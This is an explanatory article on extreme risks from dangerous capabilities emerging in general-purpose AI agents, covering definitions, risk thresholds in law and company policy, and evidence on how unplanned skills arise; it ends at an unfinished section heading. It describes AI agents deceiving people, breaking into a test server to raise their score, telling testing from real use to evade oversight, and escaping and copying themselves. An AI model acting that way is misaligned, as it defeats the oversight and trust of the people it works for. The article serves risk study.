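# Extreme risk from dangerous capabilities that emerge in general-purpose AI agents

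## What are AI agents, emergent abilities and dangerous capabilities?

General-purpose AI systems, such as those behind today's chatbots and coding assistants, learn their skills from enormous amounts of data, and their developers do not choose each skill. Most of these skills are harmless or useful, but some, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to build a weapon, could contribute to death and damage on a very large scale. AI safety researchers, who work to prevent serious harm from AI, worry that a company could unintentionally build a system with such skills, and perhaps not find out in time. This worry has become more pressing as companies have turned chatbots into agents, which can take actions as well as describe them.

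### How a model becomes an agent

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "general-purpose" when it can perform a wide variety of tasks instead of one specialised function. The core of such a system is a model, which is a neural network. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The parameters start out random, and programmers write an algorithm that adjusts them using data. Programmers don't type in facts such as "apples grow on trees", an example from an explainer by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University.

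Training begins with pretraining, in which a language model predicts the next token (which may be a word or part of one) in a stretch of text. After each prediction, the training algorithm changes the model's parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. The developer repeats this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bigger networks, more data and more computing power all improve the predictions, and the improvement is regular enough that researchers have fitted formulas to it, called scaling laws.

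Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular use. Developers then refine it by training it further on examples they have selected and by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from people who judge which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether code works or a sum is correct. Bengio and colleagues note that since early 2025 a growing share of the gains in ability has come from this later stage and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

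On its own, the model only takes in text or images and produces more of the same. To make an agent, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a website loads slowly. The software passes the request to the model together with a list of the available tools. The model writes out some reasoning and then a command, such as one to open a log file. The software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the model's input, which the model uses to produce its next command. This loop continues until the fault is fixed or the attempt runs out of time. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls the surrounding software a harness and describes an agent as a language model plus a harness. Other writers call the software a scaffold.

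A general-purpose AI agent is an AI system built on a broadly trained model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results. Its abilities depend on the model and the tools together. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) observes that a harness that gives a model control of a keyboard and mouse lets it, in principle, take any action that a person working remotely could.

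### Two meanings of "emergent"

The word "emergent" comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes a system whose behaviour is hard to predict from its parts. CSET gives ant colonies and market prices as examples, and contrasts them with a car, which an engineer can explain part by part. By that standard, everything a neural network can do is emergent, because people design only the network's simple structure and its training algorithm, and find out afterwards what the trained model can do. That sense is too broad to be much help, and discussions of AI have mostly used the word in two narrower senses.

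In one sense, an ability is emergent if nobody planned it. ChatGPT is a chatbot, yet early users found that it could produce plausible-looking chess moves, many of them illegal. *Position* (2023), a critique of popular claims about language models, argues that this is unsurprising, since the web is full of transcripts of chess games. It distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a developer did not train an ability. The first is that the training data contained nothing relevant. *Position* finds no evidence for this, and outsiders could not check it for a commercial model whose data is secret. The second is that the developer did not know the relevant material was there, in which case training is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". This is a fair criticism of some exaggerated claims, but it does not remove the safety problem, because if the data taught a model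 to break into networks, the model has that skill whether or not anyone at the company knew about the data.

In the other sense, an ability is emergent if it appears abruptly as models get larger. This usage spread after researchers, mostly at Google, published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in 2022. The standard example is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, *Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025). The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second largest, and researchers dispute whether the jump in accuracy reflects a real discontinuity or only the practice of marking each sum as simply right or wrong.

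Unplanned abilities can develop gradually, and planned ones can appear suddenly. Many skills, including some that no one at the company had in mind, improve a little with every increase in scale. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews a strict definition under which such skills do not count as emergent. When researchers train a network on an algorithmic task they chose, its error may stay flat for a long stretch and then drop sharply, which *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes as abrupt learning. This drop happens within one training run, whereas the addition example compares a smaller model with a larger one.

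Writers on AI often combine the two senses. Bengio and colleagues define emergent capabilities as ones that appear unexpectedly in training and that even someone who knew every detail of the training set-up would struggle to foresee, a definition that includes something of both. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a looser use of the word, for anything a model learns implicitly in pretraining. Krakauer and colleagues would rather drop most of this usage. They argue that in the older sciences, emergence means that a system has reorganised so that a shorter, higher-level description predicts its behaviour, much as fluid dynamics predicts the flow of water without tracking molecules. They think "learning" is an adequate word for most of what language models do.

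It is clearer to distinguish unplanned capabilities, which the developer did not set out to train, from sudden jumps, in which performance rises from near zero to high over a small increase in scale. An unplanned capability may escape attention because no one is looking for it. CSET remarks that nobody can predict a capability they did not think to measure. When a capability jumps suddenly, the developer gets no warning from smaller models, even if they are watching for that skill, and has less time to prepare safeguards. A dangerous capability that was both unplanned and sudden would be the hardest to deal with.

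### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability is what a model can do when it is well prompted and equipped, whether or not it normally does it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe it roughly as what the model would usually succeed at if it tried. They distinguish it from propensity, which is a model's behavioural tendencies. In their example, a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a biological weapon but refuses to do so has the capability without the propensity. An agent might also have the propensity without the capability, such as when it attempts a break-in for which it has no skill.

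Capabilities and propensities require different tests. To measure a capability, testers try to elicit the model's best performance. To measure a propensity, they set up an opportunity and watch what the agent does with it. *PropensityBench* (2025) tests propensity by placing an agent in a simulated environment. It treats the agent itself, rather than an outside attacker, as the possible source of harm, and assumes the agent is competent and goal-directed but not inherently malicious.

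Harm can come from misuse, in which a person deliberately applies a model's capabilities to a harmful end, or from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses means that its developer and user did not intend. The same skill can cause harm in both ways. A criminal who directs an agent to break into a hospital's records is misusing it. If a company asks an agent to raise its score on a test and the agent breaks into the computer that holds the answers, that is misalignment, because the company did not intend the break-in.

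Misalignment and misuse need different remedies, and solving one does not solve the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that even a highly capable system aligned with human goals would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but the same tension exists in present ones, since a model that reliably does what its user wants will also do so for a user with bad intentions, unless something else stops it. Google DeepMind's strategy for misuse, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is to test whether a model is capable of causing harm and, if it is, to restrict access and tighten security. Its strategy for misalignment begins with good oversight of the model's behaviour.

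### The claim that developers could build dangerous models by accident

The best-known statement of this concern is *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), a paper by 21 researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. It argues that developers could train general-purpose models with dangerous capabilities "without actively seeking these capabilities". Its reasoning is that models acquire their capabilities in training, current methods for steering training are imperfect, and the most advanced models keep displaying abilities that their developers did not foresee. Nothing in training ensures that these abilities are harmless. People could misuse dangerous ones, or a misaligned system could use them to cause harm by itself. Either could create an extreme risk, meaning harm on the order of tens of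 thousands of deaths or comparable damage and upheaval.

The argument does not depend on abilities appearing suddenly. It also covers an ability that grows steadily and measurably, as long as the developer was not aiming for it. Shevlane and colleagues do list abrupt emergence as a limit of testing, because it makes forecasts from smaller models less reliable.

They call a capability dangerous if it could contribute to harm of this size. They list nine such capabilities and describe the list as incomplete.

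| Capability | What a model with this capability could do |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Find weaknesses in computer systems, write code to exploit them, and evade detection once inside |
| Deception | Construct believable falsehoods, predict their effect on a person, and keep track of what to withhold |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change people's beliefs, even towards untruths, and get them to do things they otherwise would not |
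| Political strategy | Model many political actors at once and plan how to gain and use influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gain access to existing weapons, or give usable help in making new ones, including biological ones |
| Long-horizon planning | Make plans with many interdependent steps and adapt them to obstacles and opponents |
| AI development | Build new AI systems with dangerous capabilities, or adapt existing ones |
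| Situational awareness | Distinguish training, testing and real use, which makes it possible to behave differently in each |
| Self-proliferation | Break out of the computer it runs on, copy itself elsewhere, earn money and rent computing power |

Most of these capabilities are means of exerting influence or threatening security. Situational awareness is included because it would help a misaligned system evade human oversight. The capabilities also differ in how far they are unplanned. Companies that sell agents train them for long-horizon planning, and an agent that helps to develop AI is a commercial goal, so in those cases only the harmful application is unplanned. Cyber-offence is an intermediate case, since a programmer's assistant that can find and repair a security flaw has most of what it needs to exploit one. It is also no longer hypothetical. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop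 exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the skill of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at turning software flaws into working attacks as a step-change over earlier models. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

Shevlane and colleagues expect the worst dangers to come from several capabilities in combination. A model need not have all of them, because a user can supply the missing ones personally, by hiring people, or by using other AI systems. The authors therefore propose, as a cautious rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Such a model counts as highly dangerous even if it behaves well in ordinary use,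 and its developer would need strong controls against misuse and strong evidence about its propensities before releasing it.

For the concern as a whole to hold, four claims have to be true together:

1. Unplanned capabilities appear. Training gives models skills that their developers did not set out to give them, and does so often enough to matter.
2. Some of these capabilities are dangerous. They add substantially to what people could already do with search engines, existing software and expert help.
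3. They may arrive unnoticed. A developer may release a model, or put it to work inside the company, before anyone has found the capability. A sudden jump makes this likelier, but so does a missing or badly designed test.
4. They may be used for extreme harm. A person or a misaligned agent would have to apply them, and succeed despite safeguards and practical obstacles. Shevlane and colleagues themselves point out that even well-resourced terrorist groups bent on extreme harm often fail.

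## What counts as an extreme risk?

Any widely used product leads to some accidents, crimes and faults, so a definition of extreme risk has to set a threshold well above these. Shevlane and colleagues call a risk extreme if the harm would be very large even relative to the scale of deployment, for example tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic or environmental damage. A risk can also qualify by disrupting the social and political order, for example if states go to war, if public debate suffers a "significant erosion", or if there is "widespread disempowerment" of ordinary people, their governments and other bodies that humans run.

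The phrase about deployment seems meant to pick out harm that is out of proportion to how widely people use a model, and to exclude large totals made up of many small harms. Road traffic, for example, kills more than a million people a year, but there are over a billion vehicles, and the deaths come a few at a time, roughly in step with how much people drive. A chatbot with a billion users could contribute to many small harms in the same way.

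Shevlane and colleagues leave two kinds of harm out of their paper, although they call both important. The first is structural risk, which depends heavily on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. For example, if several governments automate military decisions because each fears falling behind, the danger comes mostly from their rivalry. The second is harm from models that do an important job badly, such as misreading medical scans. The paper excludes both because it proposes new tests for models. Testing a single model reveals little about a rivalry between governments, and testers can already check how accurately a model reads scans.

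The excluded harms can still be large. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, counts "correlated robustness failures" among the factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic. These occur when many copies of one model make the same mistake. For example, misreading scans in one hospital is an ordinary fault, but if ten thousand hospitals used the same model, its errors could kill as many people as a weapon.

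### Thresholds in law and company policy

Since 2023, lawmakers and companies have written their own definitions. California's SB 53 (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) uses the term "catastrophic risk". The law applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes similar duties. Its final version became law in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

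The European Union's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to develop and release, uses "severe harm". OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with Californian and European law.

| Term | Size of harm | Main further conditions |
|---|---|---|
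| Extreme risk, Shevlane and colleagues | Tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable social and political disruption | Comes from misuse or misalignment of a general-purpose model |
| Catastrophic risk, California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
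| Catastrophic risk, New York's RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California |
| Systemic risk, EU AI Act | No figure: a significant impact on the EU market | Specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and able to spread at scale |
| Severe harm, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition itself |
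| Systemic risk, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses | A single incident |

The American figures came from legislative bargaining rather than a theory of catastrophe. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York also began at 100 deaths, under the name "critical harm", which still appears in a comparison of the two laws in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amended act uses California's figure of 50. SB 53 requires a state agency to review each year whether its definition of a frontier model is up to date, but does not require it to review the casualty and damage figures.

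Both state laws exclude harm from information that was already publicly accessible in much the same form. They therefore cover only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. OpenAI similarly tracks only "net new" dangers, meaning those that nobody could bring about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of about 2021. New York's law also does not count a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property, so a drop in the stock market cannot push a minor incident over $1 billion.

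The EU's definition covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, which is broad enough to include almost anything. The only number in this part of the Act is a computing threshold. The Act presumes that a model belongs to the regulated class if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) gives more guidance, as part of a Code of Practice for companies whose models fall into this class. The Code is voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to sign because, according to CSET, regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act. The Code names four risks for particular attention. They include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and offensive hacking, according to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy. The fourth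 is harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework adopts all four.

OpenAI says in its Preparedness Framework that it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety measures deal with lesser harms. This definition may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had found the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI still applied the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the highest level of concern for hacking.

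### One cyberattack under six definitions

Suppose hackers use an AI agent to shut down a regional power grid in midwinter. Three hundred people die, some in hospitals whose generators fail and some in unheated homes, and repairs and other losses come to $20 billion.

This attack is not extreme by the standard of Shevlane and colleagues. Its death toll is more than thirty times too small, and its financial damage is at least five times too small. It would qualify only through its political effects, for instance if the country blamed a foreign government and went to war. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework counts grave injuries along with deaths, so the attack would meet its definition of severe harm only if it also gravely injured a few thousand people.

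Under California's SB 53, the attack easily exceeds both figures, but whether it qualifies depends on how the gang ran the agent. A cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, or if the model evaded the control of its developer or user. The attack probably qualifies if the hackers typed one instruction and left the agent alone for a week, though what makes oversight "meaningful" is open to argument. It does not qualify if they chose each target and approved each step. A good deal of criminal hacking with AI therefore falls outside SB 53 at any scale, because a person remains in charge throughout. The law has no such condition for weapons, so a model that gave a terrorist expert-level help with a nerve agent would fall within the definition even if the terrorist supervised it closely. The same will be true under New York's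 law once it takes effect.

In the EU the attack very probably counts, whoever was in charge, because hacking is one of the Code's four risks and the harm to public safety is obvious. The main doubt is whether the danger was specific to the most capable models. It wasn't if the gang could have done the same with a small model that anyone can download. The attack also meets the size threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which explicitly includes making sophisticated attacks easier for malicious people. The attack therefore counts under one of OpenAI's two documents but not the other. The company acknowledges that the two may define catastrophic risk differently, since one exists to satisfy the law and the other to manage the risks it considers most serious.

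The different consequences of each definition help explain the disagreement. Under SB 53, a risk above the threshold mostly creates duties to assess, publish and report, so a low threshold makes sense. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may have to strengthen safeguards before releasing a model capable of severe harm, and in the worst cases it has promised to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. A company would not want to delay a release or halt development over every risk of a billion-dollar loss. Shevlane and colleagues had a different purpose, to argue for tests that hardly existed in 2023.

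Also, the definitions cover risks, not individual events such as the grid attack. An agent that can shut down one grid may be able to shut down fifty, so an attack below a threshold can still be good evidence that the model behind it poses a risk above that threshold.

### Extreme, catastrophic and existential risk

People often use these three words interchangeably. "Catastrophic" is the least reliable, because the amount of harm it refers to depends on who is using it. Under California law, it can mean 51 serious injuries and no deaths. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the 2023 version of OpenAI's policy, defined it as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and explicitly included existential risk.

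An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea in roughly this form. Permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be the worst disaster in history, but about seven in eight people would survive and might rebuild. If AI systems permanently took control of the world, that could be an existential catastrophe even if few people died. The "widespread disempowerment" that Shevlane and colleagues mention would become existential if it were permanent and worldwide.

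Under this definition, the threshold for extreme risk is far below extinction. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be extreme, but that is about one person in 80,000 worldwide. Evidence of a risk at one level is therefore not automatically evidence of a risk at the next. A test showing that a model could help someone kill sixty people is enough to meet California's definition of catastrophic risk, if the other conditions hold, but it has almost no bearing on the risk of extinction.

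### Severity and probability

All of these definitions specify how bad an outcome must be, but none gives a minimum probability, so a very unlikely risk can still count as extreme. SB 53 comes closest to setting one by requiring a "foreseeable and material" risk, but it does not attach a number to either word.

Expected harm is a common way to combine the two. It multiplies the probability of each outcome by its size and adds up the results. The following figures for a single model over a year are invented.

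| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attack | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Major disaster | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| Global disaster | 0.01% | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |

The total is 1,110 expected deaths. The global disaster accounts for 90% of them, despite having only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening. By the same arithmetic, a 1 in 33,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 10 million people matters about as much as a certain repeat of the grid attack. This is why people who think an AI disaster is very unlikely may still consider it a priority.

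The result depends heavily on the probability of the global disaster, which nobody can observe directly. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 10,000, the disaster's share of the total falls from 90% to just under half, and there is no record of past AI disasters from which to tell which figure is right. The method is also easy to abuse, because anyone can make a scenario dominate the sum by imagining enough deaths. A small probability therefore needs some support, such as a capability that testers have demonstrated and a believable route from it to the harm. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm.

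### Objections to these definitions

Critics can fairly object that political disruption has no unit of measurement. Investigators can count deaths and can usually tell whether a war has started, but it is much less clear what would show a "significant erosion" in public discourse, or how much of it a model had caused. OpenAI has largely accepted this difficulty. Under its framework, the company closely tracks a danger only if tests can measure the relevant capability. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would address the risk of mass persuasion through its terms of service, by restricting political campaigning and lobbying and by monitoring how people use its models. OpenAI's later governance framework includes manipulation, as the European Code requires, but describes the company's approach as exploratory.

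Barrett and colleagues advise developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them, and they list damage to democratic processes among the factors that could make harm severe. This is the better policy for deciding what to watch, because a definition that leaves out whatever is hard to count will give more weight to explosions and epidemics than to a rigged election, regardless of how bad each would be. That does not make political disruption suitable as a legal trigger, since a company cannot sensibly report an erosion of discourse within the 15 days of discovery that California allows.

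The single-incident test in the state laws can also miss large harm that accumulates over many smaller incidents. Suppose that criminals use one model for 500 separate ransomware attacks on hospitals in a year, and that each attack kills two people and costs $10 million. Together the attacks cause 1,000 deaths and $5 billion in losses, far more than either threshold, but no single attack comes near either one. OpenAI's framework has a milder form of the same limitation, since it tracks a danger only if the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied, which excludes slow harm that could still be repaired.

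One defence of the test is that a duty to report needs an event with a date and an identifiable cause. It is hard enough to establish what a model contributed to one attack, let alone to a year's crime figures. The EU has no single-incident test, but its definition is so loose that a developer cannot tell from it whether a given harm would count. The objection still seems right about the state laws, and adding an aggregate threshold would answer most of it. Regulators may already have some discretion, because SB 53 does not define "single incident". If one agent attacked all 500 hospitals in a weekend through the same software flaw, they could naturally call that one incident.

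A broader complaint is that attention to rare disasters draws effort away from people whom AI is harming now. The definition in SB 53, for instance, does not cover biased decisions or the loss of privacy, and legislators have limited time. But passing one law does not show that it displaced another, and New York's act states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit anyone's existing rights. When Shevlane and colleagues wrote in 2023, developers already had tests for gender and racial bias, toxic language and truthfulness, but very few for harm on an extreme scale. Some work also reduces both kinds of harm. For example, a hospital that secures its network against an extreme attack is also safer from ordinary ransomware. Where staff and money are fixed, effort spent on one kind of harm does reduce what is left for the other, and how to divide it depends partly on probabilities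 that the definitions do not specify.

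## Why would a model acquire a dangerous capability nobody planned?

There are four reasons to expect that ordinary training might give a coding assistant the ability to shut down a power grid, even though its developer did not intend it. First, training a model to predict text favours any internal skill that improves its predictions. Second, harmful tasks need many of the same skills as useful ones. Third, models can combine skills in ways that did not appear in their training data. Fourth, reinforcement learning sometimes improves abilities that the developer did not score. The evidence is good for the first two reasons, suggestive for the third and mixed for the fourth.

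### Text prediction favours general skills

Pretraining strengthens any internal computation that improves the model's predictions, regardless of what else that computation could be used for. A model that can add is better at predicting the last line of a worked sum, and a model that can spot programming mistakes is better at predicting the reply to a forum post that asks why some code fails.

Researchers have followed this process most closely for induction heads, which help a model to continue patterns. Most language models are transformers, neural networks in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can work together. One attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The other, the induction head,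 uses these records to find the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again.

The researchers compared the model's predictions for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel before and after induction heads formed. Afterwards, the model was better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because earlier mentions of "Mrs Dursley" led it to expect "Dursley" again.

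No programmer wrote or asked for this copying rule. It forms because names and phrases recur in almost all text, so copying them lowers the prediction error. It also works on sequences of random tokens, so the model has learned a general procedure rather than just memorising common phrases.

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models during training. Those with at least two layers formed induction heads early, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and over the same period the benefit they got from more preceding text more than doubled. One-layer models showed neither change, which is expected if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When the researchers altered the design so that a single head could perform the mechanism, one-layer models gained the benefit too. Removing the induction heads from the simplest small models eliminated almost all of the benefit. For large models, the evidence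 was mainly correlational.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar removal experiment. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted an artificial pattern no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse without its induction heads but kept some of the ability.

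Later work has corrected part of this account. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested 12 models on a more practical skill, working out a task from ten examples in the prompt. They found that this skill depends mainly on function vector heads, which compute a compact representation of the task, rather than on induction heads. Many of the function vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simple skill made the more complex one easier to learn, which would mean that one unplanned skill helped the models acquire another.

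Copying names is harmless, but the ability to learn a task from examples lets people use a model for tasks its developer never thought of. The model acquired this ability through training that scored only its predictions.

### Harmful and useful tasks need many of the same skills

Hacking is the clearest example of this overlap. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 430 real or competition software flaws and divides the work on each flaw into three phases. Its example is a flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. In the analysis phase, the model must notice that a PHP function handles errors badly and can therefore write data outside the memory reserved for it. Next, the model writes a proof of concept, an input that crashes PHP and lets a maintainer reproduce the fault. Finally, it writes an exploit, which uses the same fault to take control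 of the server. A defender needs the analysis and usually the proof of concept, and an attacker needs both too.

The three open-weight models in the test, whose parameters anyone can download, did almost as well on dangerous work as on defensive work. They succeeded at 59–64% of the requests that the researchers classed as risky and 62–68% of those they classed as safe. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found a similar overlap in the security systems that researchers build. Of 113 such systems based on AI agents, 60 had abilities that were directly offensive or useful to both attackers and defenders.

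Similar scores don't prove that defensive skill turns into offensive skill. Saebo and colleagues tested this more directly by giving models a finished proof of concept and asking for an exploit. When the proof of concept was already close to an attack, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in 26 of 27 tasks, compared with 15 when it started from nothing. But in nine tasks where the proof of concept only showed that the faulty code could be reached, neither of the two models they tried produced an exploit. Much of the difficulty evidently lies in getting from showing that a flaw exists to gaining control through it.

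*ExploitBench* (2026) makes the same point more strongly, calling triggering a bug and exploiting it "fundamentally different tasks". A fuzzer, a simple program that feeds software large numbers of automatically generated inputs, can trigger a bug without understanding anything. *BountyBench* (2025), which used flaws that companies had paid outsiders to find, reported that agents were strong at exploiting and repairing flaws but struggled to discover new ones. A model can therefore have some security skills without having others.

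The most informative case is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, tried to remove the dangerous skill. Moonshot took security-related material out of the model's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, about nine-tenths of the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the removal. It still did better than its predecessor.

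General programming skill may not account for all of the remaining 81%, because filters miss some material. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* also describes the removal as covering reinforcement learning and mid-training, an intermediate stage that follows the bulk of pretraining. The model may therefore have learned about security from ordinary web text earlier in pretraining. Either explanation would make the skill hard for a developer to avoid, because either general programming ability is enough for most of it, or the relevant material is so widespread that a deliberate search leaves much of it in the data.

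The overlap is probably smaller in other fields. Companies train their models intensively on code, and a computer can check whether the code works. A model gets no comparable practice at growing a virus in a laboratory, so this argument gives less reason to expect unplanned skill with biological weapons. A model can still learn a lot of biology from text, however.

### Models can combine skills in new ways

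A harmful task may also need a combination of skills that appears nowhere in the training data. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) argues mathematically that models should acquire many such combinations as they grow.

They assume that language draws on a large set of basic skills and that each passage of text requires a random combination of several. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To work out that "they" means the councilmen, a reader needs grammar, an understanding of cause and effect, and some knowledge of permits and demonstrations. They define a model's competence at a skill as the share of passages requiring that skill for which it answers comprehension questions correctly.

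The theory does not explain how training works. It takes a scaling law as given, such as this one:

L = 1.61 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here L is the model's average prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The constant 1.61 is the unpredictability of language itself, since even a perfect model could not know exactly which word a writer will choose. The other two terms are avoidable error, and they fall by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes in comprehension fall at about the same rate as this avoidable error. Their argument then runs as follows:

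1. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 10% of passages and that each passage uses eight skills. Because the skills are mixed at random, the mistakes cannot pile up on too many of them. The theorem guarantees that at least 80% of the skills go right in at least 69% of the passages that need them.
2. The developer makes the model and its data ten times larger. The model now makes mistakes in 5% of passages.
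3. Join the passages together at random, two at a time. At most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake. Each one uses sixteen skills, which can equally well be counted as eight random pairs of skills.
4. The calculation for pairs is now identical to the earlier calculation for single skills. The larger model is therefore at least as good at pairs as the smaller one was at single skills.

Another tenfold increase gives the same result for sets of four, and a further tenfold increase gives it for sets of eight. The argument doesn't require the model to have seen each combination during training.

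We can judge whether it could have seen them by counting the possible combinations. With 1,000 basic skills, the number of possible sets of four is 1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 ÷ 24, or about 41.4 billion. The table compares such counts with the 15.5 trillion tokens used to pretrain the model in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025).

| Skills in each set | Possible sets from 1,000 skills | Training tokens available per set |
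|---|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 | 31 million |
| 3 | 166 million | 93,000 |
| 4 | 41.4 billion | 374 |
| 5 | 8.25 trillion | 1.9 |

Training data could cover all forty-one billion sets of four skills, because it has enough tokens for a long paragraph on each. For sets of five, there are fewer than two tokens per set, although this somewhat understates the coverage because a passage that uses ten skills illustrates 252 different sets of five. In Arora and Goyal's own example, the shortage is too large for such overlap to make up. With 10,000 skills in sets of eight and a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, there are about 250 trillion sets for every token. A model that was competent at even a tiny fraction of those sets must have learned nearly all of that fraction without an example.

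*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) provides some experimental support. The researchers picked random sets from a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and asked models to use all of them in a few sentences on a topic such as sewing or duelling. Most models struggled with three skills. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did reasonably well with five. The researchers estimated that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers used a combination of skills and topic absent from its training data.

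Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, then trained smaller models on about 14,000 short texts, each combining up to three skills. These were all literary and rhetorical skills, but the test used others, including logic and common-sense reasoning. One model with 13 billion parameters improved from 4% to 37% at combining three of these held-out skills, so it had apparently learned something about combining skills in general. The gains were much smaller for larger sets, from 1% to 9% for four skills and from 0% to 2% for five.

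These experiments make it likely that models can do things they saw no example of, but they fall far short of showing that a model will combine programming, networking and deception into an attack. One wrong step can end a break-in, while a model that writes a clumsy metaphor in Skill-Mix loses one mark. Skills in real text also come in clusters rather than random mixtures, and Arora and Goyal guarantee competence only on text that resembles the training data. They acknowledge that a model may fail to learn many individual skills and combinations of them.

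### Reinforcement learning can improve skills that nobody scored

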